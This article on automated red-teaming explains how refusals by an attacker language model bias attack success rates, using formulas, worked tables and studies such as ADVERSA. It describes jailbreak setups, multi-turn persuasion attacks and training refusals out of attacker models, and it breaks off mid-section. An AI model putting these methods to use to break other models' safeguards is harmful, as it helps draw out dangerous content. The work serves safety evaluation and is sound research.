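# When the attacker model refuses: the validity of red-teaming one language model with another

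## How one model red-teams another, and where the attacker can refuse

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out what harmful behaviour a determined user could get from it. People did this by hand at first and still do, but human testers are expensive. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, the attacker, converses with the model under test, the defender, and tries to make it misbehave. A judge (usually another model, sometimes a person) decides whether the defender's replies count as failures. Developers and researchers then use the scores to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works.

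Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service assistant will write a phishing email. It gives that goal to an attacker model, itself a commercial chatbot with safety training, and plans ten exchanges. The attacker tries two pretexts, and the assistant declines both. At the third exchange, the attacker writes that it is not comfortable continuing, and the software closes the conversation. The judge found nothing harmful in the assistant's two replies, so the result is recorded as "resisted", even though the assistant faced only two of the ten planned attacks and might have complied with one of the other eight. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, encountered this problem in a real test and warned that lost turns inflate a defender's apparent resistance.

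### The loop

The basic setup goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which one model wrote test cases for another and a classifier identified those that drew a harmful reply. Later systems feed the result back to the attacker so that it can try again. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) find that a family of automated attacks uses this same cycle.

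A run starts from an objective, the misbehaviour the attacker must bring about. The tester puts the objective and a description of the job into the attacker's standing instructions. The attacker writes a message, the defender replies, and the judge scores the reply as a yes or no or on a scale. If the reply doesn't meet the objective, the attacker reads it, along with the judge's score in some systems, and writes its next message. One attacker message and the defender's reply make up a turn.

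The loop also needs a stopping rule. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, stopped it when the judge reported a success or the attacker ran out of attempts. Their defender received each message without the earlier ones. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*, also let the two models hold a conversation of up to five turns, in which the defender received the earlier turns with each new message and the judge scored its latest reply in the context of the whole exchange.

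Neither of those stopping conditions covers an attacker that refuses to write the next message. The attacker can refuse at the first turn, when it has read only its instructions, or later, once the conversation has become more explicit. Owiredu-Ashley therefore added a rule under which the software logs the refusal, sends the defender nothing, moves on to the next turn, and stops after two refusals in a row. Without such a rule, the loop may send the attacker's refusal to the defender as if it were an attack. The defender then answers politely, and the judge correctly finds the answer harmless.

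Testers also differ over which replies count. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both attacker and judge, and the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scores only the final turn, arguing that counting a success at any turn gives a single attack several chances. Both rules are defensible, but the first is closer to measuring the risk from repeated attempts and the second the risk from one finished attack. A refusal by the attacker also affects the two scores differently. If the attacker plans to make its real attempt on the last turn and quits before then, final-turn scoring has no real attempt to count.

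### What the score counts

The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of conversations in which the judge finds that the attacker reached its objective. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used ASR.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version of the attack success rate (ASR). For each objective, the attacker may draw up to K replies from the defender, and the objective counts as reached if at least one reply passes the judge. The ASR is the number of objectives reached divided by the number tried. The formula allows fewer than K replies per objective, so a run can stop once it has succeeded. Stopping early is harmless in that case, but a run that is short because the attacker gave up also fits the formula and is counted as a zero.

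Two further quantities bring the difference out. Exposure is the number of real attack turns that a defender actually received. Truncation is the loss of planned attack turns, whether the attacker skips single turns or the conversation ends early. Here are four invented conversations, each with a plan of ten turns:

| What happened | Exposure | Attack turns lost | Entry in the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
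| The judge finds a success at turn 2 and the run stops | 2 | 0 | Success |
| The attacker makes ten attacks and all fail | 10 | 0 | Failure |
| The attacker refuses at turn 3 and the run stops | 2 | 8 | Failure |
| The attacker refuses at turn 5, then resumes, and all its attacks fail | 9 | 1 | Failure |

The ASR is 25 percent, with the last three rows counted as the same result. Low exposure alone is not enough to identify the problem, since the first and third conversations both have an exposure of two. In the first, the result was already settled, so the remaining eight turns could not change it.

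Attacker refusal, which causes the problems in the third and fourth rows, means a turn in which the attacker declines to write an attack, either openly or by producing something harmless instead. In a transcript, it can look nearly identical to a refusal by the defender. But a defender's refusal is the result testers want, while an attacker's refusal means the defender was never tested on that turn. The refusal may also come from the provider's content filter rather than the attacker model, and *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) logs these blocks separately from refusals the model writes itself.

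A safety-trained judge has to grade the kind of text it was trained to avoid, and Owiredu-Ashley suggests that this may lead it to undercount successful attacks. Wan and colleagues found the opposite error. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from one defender that the human annotator had not counted as harmful. A simple keyword check recognised 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, which the classifier had flagged for mentioning the subject.

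### Why safety-trained models decline the role

The attacker model writes manipulative messages to elicit harmful content. A request for such messages looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or from someone who intends to misuse them, and the model usually cannot check which.

Developers have written down how they want their models to handle this. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers how much weight to give to context Claude cannot verify. It says Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. It also says Claude should refuse to produce content that would give real help to someone seeking to cause mass casualties, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, because a mistake could do too much harm. Any of this guidance can apply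 to a red-team objective. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) likewise describes reasons for refusing developers as well as ordinary users, so a model may refuse even the person who built the test.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about declining, and should not deliberately do weak work while implying that it is its best. This matters to a tester because an open refusal is visible in the log, while a weak message that only resembles an attack goes through the loop like any other turn.

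In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused many research tasks, and refused far more often when the stated motive concerned safety. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused much less. In one case from the institute's own work, the model said that it did not want to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities, a description that also fits red-teaming. These were research tasks and not attack conversations, so the refusal rates do not apply to red-teaming, but they suggest that refusal depends on the particular model and on how the tester describes the task, and that a newer model may refuse more than its predecessor.

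Early studies mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13b or Mixtral-8x7b, because safety-aligned models typically refuse to take part, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. When Chao and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as the attacker, it succeeded on 69 percent of objectives, compared with 88 percent for Mixtral and 78 percent for the much smaller Vicuna. They attributed the gap partly to GPT-3.5's safety alignment. *HarmBench* (2024) notes that Mixtral still refused direct requests for egregious behaviour, even though its training included no specific safety measures. Testers can now also train a model to attack, as with *GPT-Red* (2026), but many still use general-purpose models that may refuse.

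### When two attack success rates can be compared

Losing a few turns can do more than make a score noisier. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The paper examines when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates at all, starting from the example of a clinical trial.

In their example, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about patients in general, for whom the percentages are only estimates. The exact quantity a score is meant to estimate is its estimand, which here is the chance that a patient of this kind survives three years on a given treatment. Suppose the researchers had instead followed patients on the new treatment for two years and the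 others for three. The first group might do better only because its members had less time in which to die. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the two percentages would still estimate survival over different lengths of time.

A red-teaming threat model specifies what counts as a success, which population of objectives the test draws on, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including its resources. The tester must also decide how to combine single attempts into a result for each objective, for instance whether one success in many tries is enough. Together these choices define the estimand, a probability of success, which the attack success rate (ASR) estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing, and measurement validity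 requires that each ASR be a sound measurement of its own probability.

Published work breaks the first condition more often than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart a comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and its rival 31 percent against the same defender. The winner had 392 replies per objective in which to find a success and the loser had one. An attack that works one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with a probability of 98 percent. Nguyen and colleagues saw a ranking flip for a similar reason. One attack led another by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies per objective and its rival only one, and it trailed by 50 points when each could draw five. (The change also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

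A conversation cut from ten turns to four has the same defect as the trial with unequal follow-up. Suppose a defender has a 10 percent chance of giving in on each attack turn. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one success in K turns is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^K, or 65 percent for ten turns and 34 percent for four. On average, the same defender will therefore look almost twice as vulnerable against an attacker that continues for all ten turns as against one that always quits after the fourth.

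Real conversations don't fit this formula exactly, because each turn builds on the ones before. When Kour and colleagues had Mixtral attack itself, the gains from further turns shrank after the third or fourth, so stopping such an attack at four would lose little. But the multi-turn attacks in *GPT-Red* may steer the conversation for several turns before making the harmful request, so stopping early could remove the only turn that mattered. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the attack, and a tester cannot infer it from the number of missing turns.

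The red-team case is worse than the trial in one respect. Trial researchers fix a follow-up period in the protocol, but when an attacker refuses, the length of the test varies between conversations even though the protocol specifies ten turns. A tester could accept this and redefine the estimand as success by this attacker, refusals included. That estimand is legitimate, and it is useful if the worry is that people will use the same chatbot to attack the defender. But it describes the two models together and gives little information about how well the defender would withstand ten real attacks. If the tester keeps the ten-turn estimand, the second condition fails instead, because a four-turn conversation recorded as a ten-turn failure is not a valid measurement of it.

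Standardising the test does not guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with judges. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of harmless replies it wrongly flags. If the true probability of success is α, the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In their example, two defenders both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each one's replies correctly. But the mix of false positives and missed successes differs between the defenders, so their expected scores are 60 and 46 percent. A shared attacker can distort the comparison in a similar way if it stops attacking one defender sooner than another.

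## What an attacker's refusal does to the measured result

Each time an attacker refuses, the defender has one fewer chance to fail, so the attack success rate (ASR) usually drops. How far it drops depends partly on how often the attacker refuses and partly on how the software handles refusals.

### A formula for the lost attacks

Let p be the chance that a real attack turn succeeds, r the chance that the attacker refuses on a given turn, and T the number of turns in the plan. The software skips a refused turn and moves on, but the refused turn still uses up one of the T. A turn then produces a success only if the attacker writes an attack, which has probability 1 − r, and the defender gives in to it, which has probability p. So the chance of success on any one turn is p(1 − r), and the chance that all T turns pass without a success is (1 − p(1 − r))^T. Subtracting this from one gives the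 expected score:

ASR = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^T

Suppose a defender gives in to 10 percent of real attacks and each conversation is planned for ten turns. If the attacker never refuses, the expected ASR is 65.1 percent. It falls to 51.6 percent if the attacker refuses 30 percent of the time, and to 14.0 percent if it refuses 85 percent of the time. In preliminary runs by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write an attack. At that rate, a ten-turn conversation contains 1.5 real attacks on average, and one conversation in five contains none.

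The loss is much larger if the first refusal ends the conversation. To succeed on turn 4, for example, the attacker must first get through three turns on which it neither refused nor succeeded. Each such turn has probability c = (1 − r)(1 − p), and adding up the chances of success on turns 1 to T gives

ASR = p(1 − r) × (1 − c^T) / (1 − c)

For the same defender and a refusal rate of 30 percent, this comes to 18.7 percent. Owiredu-Ashley's rule, which skips single refusals and stops after two in a row, falls between the two. The table gives the expected ASR for the same defender (p = 0.10, T = 10) under each rule:

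| Chance of refusal per turn | Skip refused turns | Stop after two in a row | Stop at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.30 | 51.6% | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| 0.50 | 40.1% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.85 | 14.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Stopping at the first refusal lowers the ASR so much because the chance of at least one refusal grows with each turn. An attacker that refuses 30 percent of the time has less than a 3 percent chance of getting through ten turns without refusing. Planning longer conversations doesn't solve this, because the ASR can never rise above 18.9 percent if the test stops at the first refusal. If the tester skips refusals instead, planning 30 turns narrows the gap between a refusing and a non-refusing attacker from 13.5 points to about 7, because even the refusing attacker gets many chances.

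Real attackers can produce either extreme. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes a system for long multi-turn attacks that needs the attacker to fill in a structured plan on every turn. It reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested, meaning models trained to follow users' requests, refused the role. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes answered with a refusal that the software could not parse, so the run could not continue, as in the last column of the table. At other times it filled in every field correctly but never wrote a real attack. Such a conversation can run to its full length with an exposure of zero, in which case r is 1 in the formula and the ASR is 0, however weak the defender.

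### How a weaker defender can come out ahead

A test can still rank two defenders correctly when the attacker sometimes refuses. If the attacker refuses equally often against both, the formula lowers both scores but keeps their order. Suppose 10 percent of real attacks succeed against defender A and 7 percent against defender B. Without refusals, they score 65.1 and 51.6 percent. If the attacker refuses 85 percent of the time against both, they score 14.0 and 10.0 percent. The scores still show that A is weaker, but the gap has shrunk from 13.5 points to 4, and a small test could easily miss it.

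If the attacker refuses half its turns against A and none against B, A scores 40.1 percent and B still scores 51.6 percent, so A looks safer by 11.5 points even though it is easier to break. Running more conversations would not correct the ranking and would make the tester more confident in it.

When refused turns are skipped, the order of the two defenders reverses once the attacker refuses more than 30 percent of its turns against A. At exactly 30 percent they tie, because 0.10 × 0.7 is 0.07. An ASR from such a test therefore cannot distinguish a stronger defender from a weaker one whose attacker refuses more, so the tester also has to know how often the attacker refused against each. If the first refusal ends the conversation, a refusal rate of just over 5 percent against A reverses the order.

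The same attacker can refuse at different rates against different defenders, because it reads the defender's replies before it writes its next message. One defender may decline in two neutral sentences, while another may explain at length why the request is unethical. The longer reply may trigger refusal behavior that the attacker learned in its own safety training. Owiredu-Ashley suspected something like this in a real test, described below.

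### What the formula assumes

The formula treats turns as independent, with the same p and r each time. It also assumes that refusal is unrelated to whether the missing attack would have worked. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simpler formula for repeated attempts, on which this one is based, may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty, and a multi-turn attack on a mixed set of objectives involves both.

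Unequal difficulty usually makes the formula overstate the ASR. Suppose 20 percent of attack turns succeed on half of the objectives and none succeed on the other half. The average is still 10 percent, but after ten turns without refusals the ASR is 44.6 percent instead of 65.1 percent, because more attempts don't help with the second half. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in experiments on two Llama 2 models, in which they varied the settings that control how random the output is. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings, yet the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose. The more random settings lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and 49 tries were enough to produce a success on many of those.

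*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The probability that all N attempts on a request fail then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests almost never succeed. For a stream of prompts in which only some are harmful, the paper replaces N with the expected number of harmful ones. A refused turn can be treated like a harmless prompt, so N becomes N(1 − r), where r is the attacker's refusal rate. With α = 0.5 and a refusal rate of 30 percent, the share of requests for which every attempt fails rises by about a fifth. The formula holds only for large N, so it may not apply to a ten-turn conversation.

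The effect on the ASR also depends on which objectives the attacker refuses. In the example with two halves, an attacker that refuses 30 percent of turns on every objective lowers the ASR from 44.6 to 38.9 percent. If the same number of refusals all fall on the half where every attack would fail anyway, the ASR stays at 44.6 percent. If they all fall on the other half, it drops by more than 16 points, to 28.3 percent.

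Timing matters in a similar way, because attacks differ in when they succeed. *PsychJail* (2026) tests an attack that uses persuasion over up to five turns. Against each of its four defenders, the median successful attack succeeded on turn 1, and the average was between turns 1.20 and 1.37. In many other attacks, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes, the harmful objective may become clear only after several turns.

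Suppose a ten-turn attack has a 50 percent chance of success on one turn and a 1 percent chance on each of the others. Without refusals, its ASR is 54.3 percent wherever the strong turn falls. If the attacker quits after turn 5, the ASR is still 52.0 percent when the strong turn comes first, but only 4.9 percent when it would have come last. A refusal on turn 1 can instead do more harm when the strong turn comes first. The attack then loses most of its ASR if the attacker carries on as if the opening had happened, but very little if the attacker makes its opening attack a turn late.

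### Three refusals in ADVERSA

Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA*, which first appeared in March 2026, is small enough to recount by hand, and its three attacker refusals show how hard the formula is to apply in practice. The attacker was a version of Llama-3.1-70B that Owiredu-Ashley had trained further to reduce refusals. The defenders were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each faced the same five objectives: one for a phishing email, one for a fake academic abstract, two for malicious code and one for a violation of privacy. Each defender had one conversation of up to ten turns per objective, for 15 conversations in total.

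The attacker saw the defender's replies but not the scores. The three models that served as defenders were also the judges, so each model judged its own replies along with the others'. They scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more, it counted as a success and the conversation ended.

Four of the 15 conversations (26.7 percent) succeeded. Claude complied on two objectives, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 on one each. Three of the successes came on the first turn. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused to write the phishing email on turn 1 but complied on turn 2, after the attacker reframed the request. No defender complied after turn 2, and scores in the failed conversations tended to settle between 1 and 2.

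All three attacker refusals came in conversations with Gemini, two on one malicious-code objective and one on the other. Owiredu-Ashley tentatively suggested that the wording of Gemini's early refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, r depends on the defender, and that dependence can reverse a ranking.

The evidence for this is weak. The attacker had 115 turns in total on which it could have refused, 41 of them against Gemini. If three refusals fell on those turns at random, all three would land on the same defender about 11 percent of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because two of the three refusals came from a single conversation.

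The paper says that Gemini lost 3 of its 10 possible attack turns across the five conversations, but 10 was the limit for each conversation. The paper also reports that Gemini's conversations lasted 8.2 rounds on average, so the five had 41 rounds in total, and the attacker refused in 3 of them, or 7.3 percent.

The later conference version, which Owiredu-Ashley wrote with three co-authors, prints the score of every round, and these scores confirm the recount. Gemini received 38 real attacks, Claude 32 and GPT-5.2 42. Gemini thus faced six more than Claude, although the conference version says that their success rates are not directly comparable because Gemini faced fewer effective attacks. Claude's total is low because two of its conversations ended when the attack succeeded on the first turn, so it is fairer to compare only the conversations in which every attack failed. In those, Claude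 received all 30 planned attacks over three conversations, GPT-5.2 all 40 over four, and Gemini 37 of 40 over four.

So the loss was much smaller than the paper states. It could still have mattered, because the refusals occurred in two separate conversations, and the attack failed in both. If a missing attack had succeeded in each, the attacker would have achieved three of five objectives against Gemini instead of one, compared with two against Claude. The lost 7.3 percent of turns could therefore have changed which of the two models appeared more vulnerable.

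Three out of five is an upper limit, though, and an unlikely one. Of the 38 real attacks on Gemini, one succeeded. If the three missing attacks had the same success rate, the chance that at least one would have worked is about 8 percent. The remaining replies in the two affected conversations all scored 1 or 2, which makes success on the missing turns seem even less likely. But an attack for one of the two objectives had succeeded against Claude on the first turn, so the attacker could clearly write an effective attack for that objective.

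Each pairing had only one conversation, which is a bigger problem for the ranking. The attacker's messages are partly random, so a second run would have produced different attacks and perhaps different successes. If two defenders each had a 30 percent chance of giving in on each objective, their totals over five conversations would differ by at least one about 73 percent of the time. The difference between Claude's total of two and Gemini's total of one would therefore mean little even if the attacker had never refused. Owiredu-Ashley, who had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, warns against reading any of the figures as a stable property of a model. The test shows that an attacker trained to refuse less can still refuse, and that its refusals may fall unevenly, but it cannot show which of the three defenders is safest.

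### Attackers that withdraw after succeeding

A much larger experiment shows that an attacker can also refuse after its attack has worked, which the formula leaves out. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026; first circulated in August 2025) used four reasoning models as attackers. These models work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer. The attackers pursued 70 harmful objectives against nine defenders in ten-turn conversations, for a total of 25,200 attack messages. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, and it was reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

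| Attacker | Success rate | Average harm score | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.845 | Refuses or summarises after a success |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.192 | Keeps asking for more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.704 | Thanks the defender and stops asking |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 | Reveals its tactics or switches sides |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest success rate, but Grok 3 Mini has the highest average harm, partly because the two attackers behaved differently after a success. DeepSeek-R1 often recognised that the defender had produced harmful content, cited ethical or safety concerns and withdrew, despite instructions to continue. In other conversations it began to summarise the defender's replies. In both cases, the remaining replies were mostly harmless, which lowered the average. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for details, so its average stayed high or rose.

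DeepSeek-R1's lead in success rate is small. The rates correspond to 63 of the 70 objectives for DeepSeek-R1 and 61 for Grok 3 Mini, and the confidence intervals in Hagendorff and colleagues' preprint overlap almost entirely. The two were probably about equally able to obtain a harmful reply. They differed mainly in how much they persisted after getting one, so a tester who ranked attackers by average harm would be measuring persistence as well as the ability to break a defender.

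The scoring method also raises the success rates. An attacker apparently succeeded on an objective if any of the nine defenders complied on any of the ten turns. That allows up to 90 replies per objective, so the success rate can be high even if each attempt is weak. DeepSeek-R1's 90 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often it would break a particular defender. Defenders varied widely. Across all four attackers combined, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply on 2.9 percent of the objectives and DeepSeek-V3 on 90 percent.

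Qwen3 235B failed for other reasons. It often told the defender which tactics it was about to use, and it sometimes confused the two roles and tried to prevent the attack it had been told to carry out. This role confusion counts as attacker refusal, but a keyword search for apologies would miss it because the model never openly declined.

The role confusion explains only part of the result. Defenders refused 2,003 of Qwen3's 6,300 messages, more than they refused from any other attacker, so many of its messages must have been recognisable as attacks. Its low success rate combines turns on which it didn't attack with turns on which it attacked badly, and a tester can't tell them apart from the rate alone. A tester who used only Qwen3 would have judged all nine defenders fairly robust.

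An attacker can also do badly without refusing. As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, as the attacker on ten of the objectives. They chose it because its weak safety training made refusals rare. Only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score.

### The same refusal under different scoring rules

If the worst reply in a conversation has already met the threshold, DeepSeek-R1's withdrawal cannot lower a score based on that reply. But when the threshold is as strict as 5 out of 5, an attacker that receives a reply scored 4 and stops as if the task were complete will be recorded as having failed, although one more question might have produced a 5. Hagendorff and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Flash's early withdrawals typically kept the harm score below its theoretical maximum.

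Other scoring rules are affected more directly. Imagine a defender whose first three replies score 0 and whose next seven would all score 5 if the attacker kept going. The table shows how it fares when the attacker quits just after the first success or just before it. Turns without an attack score 0 in every column except the last, which leaves them out:

| Attacker's behaviour | Worst reply | Reply on turn 10 | Average of ten turns | Average of real attack turns |
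|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Refuses from turn 5 on | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Refuses from turn 4 on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker refuses one turn earlier, the worst-reply score can change from complete failure of the defender to complete success, while the final-turn score is 0 in both cases. *SEMA-Auto* scores the final turn and accepts that this will miss some successes, which it treats as ones the attacker did not detect. This is reasonable for an attacker that gets a harmful reply by chance and continues, but it fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly, since that model often withdrew because it had detected the success.

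Average harm can even rank defenders wrongly. A defender that gives full instructions on turn 2, and then only has to reply to the attacker's thanks, averages 0.5 over ten turns. Another that gives only vague remarks, scored 1 point each, averages 1.0 and looks twice as harmful. *PsychJail* raises a related objection to statistics taken over whole conversations. When most successes come on the first turn, the later turns mainly show what the attacker does after it has succeeded.

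Excluding the turns on which the attacker refused doesn't solve the problem, and it can reverse the direction of the bias. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, Claude Opus 4.6 faced all ten attacks on one of the malicious-code objectives. Its replies scored 3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.9 on the scale from 1 to 5. If the attacker had refused from turn 4 on, the average of the three remaining turns would have been 3.0. Claude would have looked more compliant than it was, because it resisted most of the attacks on the excluded turns.

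Cutting a conversation short can never raise its worst-reply score, but it can raise or lower its average score. A tester therefore cannot correct for refusals by adding a fixed number of points to every defender's score, because the correction depends on which turns were lost and how the score treats them. Sometimes the success rate needs no correction, as when DeepSeek-R1 withdrew after a top-scoring reply.

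## Choosing the attacker model

The choice of attacker largely determines how many refusals a test will contain. The best choice depends on whose attack the test should imitate, so it is not always the model that refuses least.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its assistant can withstand a determined fraudster. If one chatbot refuses to help, the fraudster will try another or write the messages by hand. A refusal by the attacker model in this test is therefore measurement error, because it ends an attack that the real fraudster would have continued. But the bank may be worried about an opportunist who has only an ordinary commercial chatbot. The chatbot's refusal would protect the bank from this person, so refusals belong in the score.

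The tester should still count refusals separately from failed attacks. Suppose the attacker refuses at the start of 40 out of 100 conversations and succeeds in 12 of the other 60. The opportunist's success rate is 12 percent, but attacks succeeded in 20 percent of the conversations where the attacker didn't refuse. The bank needs both numbers, because the chatbot's provider could change its safety training, and the 12 percent would then change even if the assistant stayed the same. The tester can't infer the fraudster's success rate from the 20 percent, because the 40 refused objectives may have been easier or harder than the rest. The tester also has to decide what the opportunist does after a refusal, since one who opens a second chatbot is a greater threat than one who gives up.

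### Commercial models with safety training

A commercial model is the natural choice of attacker for the opportunist. It is also tempting for the fraudster, because the best commercial models are very capable and need no preparation. Owiredu-Ashley saw GPT-4 refuse about 85 percent of the time, but that figure is out of date, and refusal rates vary widely among newer models.

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) measured how willing several recent models were to attack. The attacker had five turns to persuade a defender to write an essay against a scientific or historical consensus, such as one defending creationism or denying the Holocaust. Three models attacked each other and themselves, with ten conversations per pairing on each of six topics, 540 in total. A classifier checked whether the attacker's first message asked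 for the essay.

| Attacker | Asked for the essay on turn 1 | Lowest rate on any topic | Conversations that produced an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 83% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 0% | 34% |

Grok never refused the attacker role, yet it obtained the fewest essays. Opus obtained the most, and would probably have obtained more if an output limit had not cut off some of its messages mid-sentence. As a defender, Grok was the hardest of the three to persuade and wrote the essay in 11 percent of conversations, against 51 percent for Opus, so its willingness to attack doesn't mean that it lacks safety training. A tester therefore can't predict how a model will behave as an attacker from how well it resists attacks.

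Checking only the attacker's first message can miss most of its refusals. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to push another copy of the model towards unsafe medical advice in 466 four-turn conversations. Turn 1 was a fixed question, and the attacker wrote the other three. Its instructions described it as a red-teaming researcher, but it refused 8 percent of the time on turn 2, 32 percent on turn 3 and 54 percent on turn 4. GPT-4o-mini, in the same role, never refused in 1,398 turns.

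On turn 2, the Claude attacker was more successful than GPT-4o-mini, even though it refused 37 times. The Claude defender gave unsafe replies to 49.4 percent of the Claude attacker's messages and 28.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. By turn 4, GPT-4o-mini's rate had fallen to 4.1 percent. A tester who had used only GPT-4o-mini might conclude that Claude becomes safer the longer someone pushes it. The Claude attacker's early success casts doubt on that conclusion, but it refused too often on later turns to show whether the conclusion is wrong.

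### Models with little safety training

Early studies usually used attacker models with little safety training. These models are often cheap, and if their weights are public, the tester can keep an exact copy and repeat the test years later.

Of the models tried in *ATTCK-R*, only the Qwen-3 family consistently agreed to attack across all 100 objectives in a standard set. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for 16, 21 and 17 percent of the objectives against three different defenders, and these attacks were typically weak. According to the paper, reproducible red-teaming currently depends on a compliant model happening to exist.

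A model family's reputation isn't a reliable guide either. All three Qwen3.5 models that Nogueira and colleagues tried, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, refused to ask for Holocaust denial on turn 1. Qwen3 235B, from the same generation that *ATTCK-R* found so compliant, was the model that sometimes switched sides in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues. These tests used different instructions and objectives, which may explain the contrast, but a tester's own will also differ from those used in these tests.

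The more serious drawback is that willing models are often weak. In Nogueira and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, asked for the essay in 93 percent of conversations. It obtained one from Qwen3.5-397B only 10 percent of the time, while Opus did so 40 percent of the time.

### Models with their refusals trained out

A tester who wants a willing and capable attacker can take a strong open model and train it further so that it stops refusing. Panfilov and colleagues did this to all 22 attackers in the largest comparison of its kind, which covered more than 600 attacker-defender pairs. They were studying how an attacker's general capability affects its success. If the more capable models had also refused more often, they would have looked like worse attackers than they were, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of capability from the effect of refusals.

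As a side effect of the training, many of the altered attackers began to answer the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the defender to answer it, and Panfilov and colleagues had to train them further to correct this. The transcript of such an attacker contains no refusal, but no attack either. The training changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 4 points out of 100. But several models scored clearly worse on a test of following instructions, and Qwen-2.5-72B dropped 18 points. An attacker with that weakness may drift from its objective in a long conversation. The smallest models were the hardest to alter and often produced incoherent text.

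This kind of training can also leave some refusals behind, like the three in Owiredu-Ashley's test. It normally requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. Their developers can make such versions themselves. *GPT-Red* describes experiments with an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker, and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute helpful-only variants, with certain guardrails removed, for its work on biological misuse. Most outside testers have no such access. A model that no longer refuses is also dangerous if it leaks, which is one reason *ATTCK-R* did not create one and called for controlled facilities instead.

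### How capable the attacker has to be

Once refusals were no longer an obstacle, Panfilov and colleagues ran four published attack methods on 50 objectives from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three methods use single messages and one uses a conversation. They counted an objective as reached if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and scored each attacker-target pair by its most successful method.

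An attacker's average success across all defenders rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.8. More capable defenders were harder to break. As defender capability increased, attack success fell slowly until the defender overtook the strongest attacker, then quickly.

To describe this, the researchers used the logit, logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Near the top of the exam, a few extra points therefore count for more than they do in the middle. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and d the defender's, the capability gap is

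δ = logit(a) − logit(d)

and the model of the ASR is

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The researchers fitted k and b separately for each defender. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give the following predictions:

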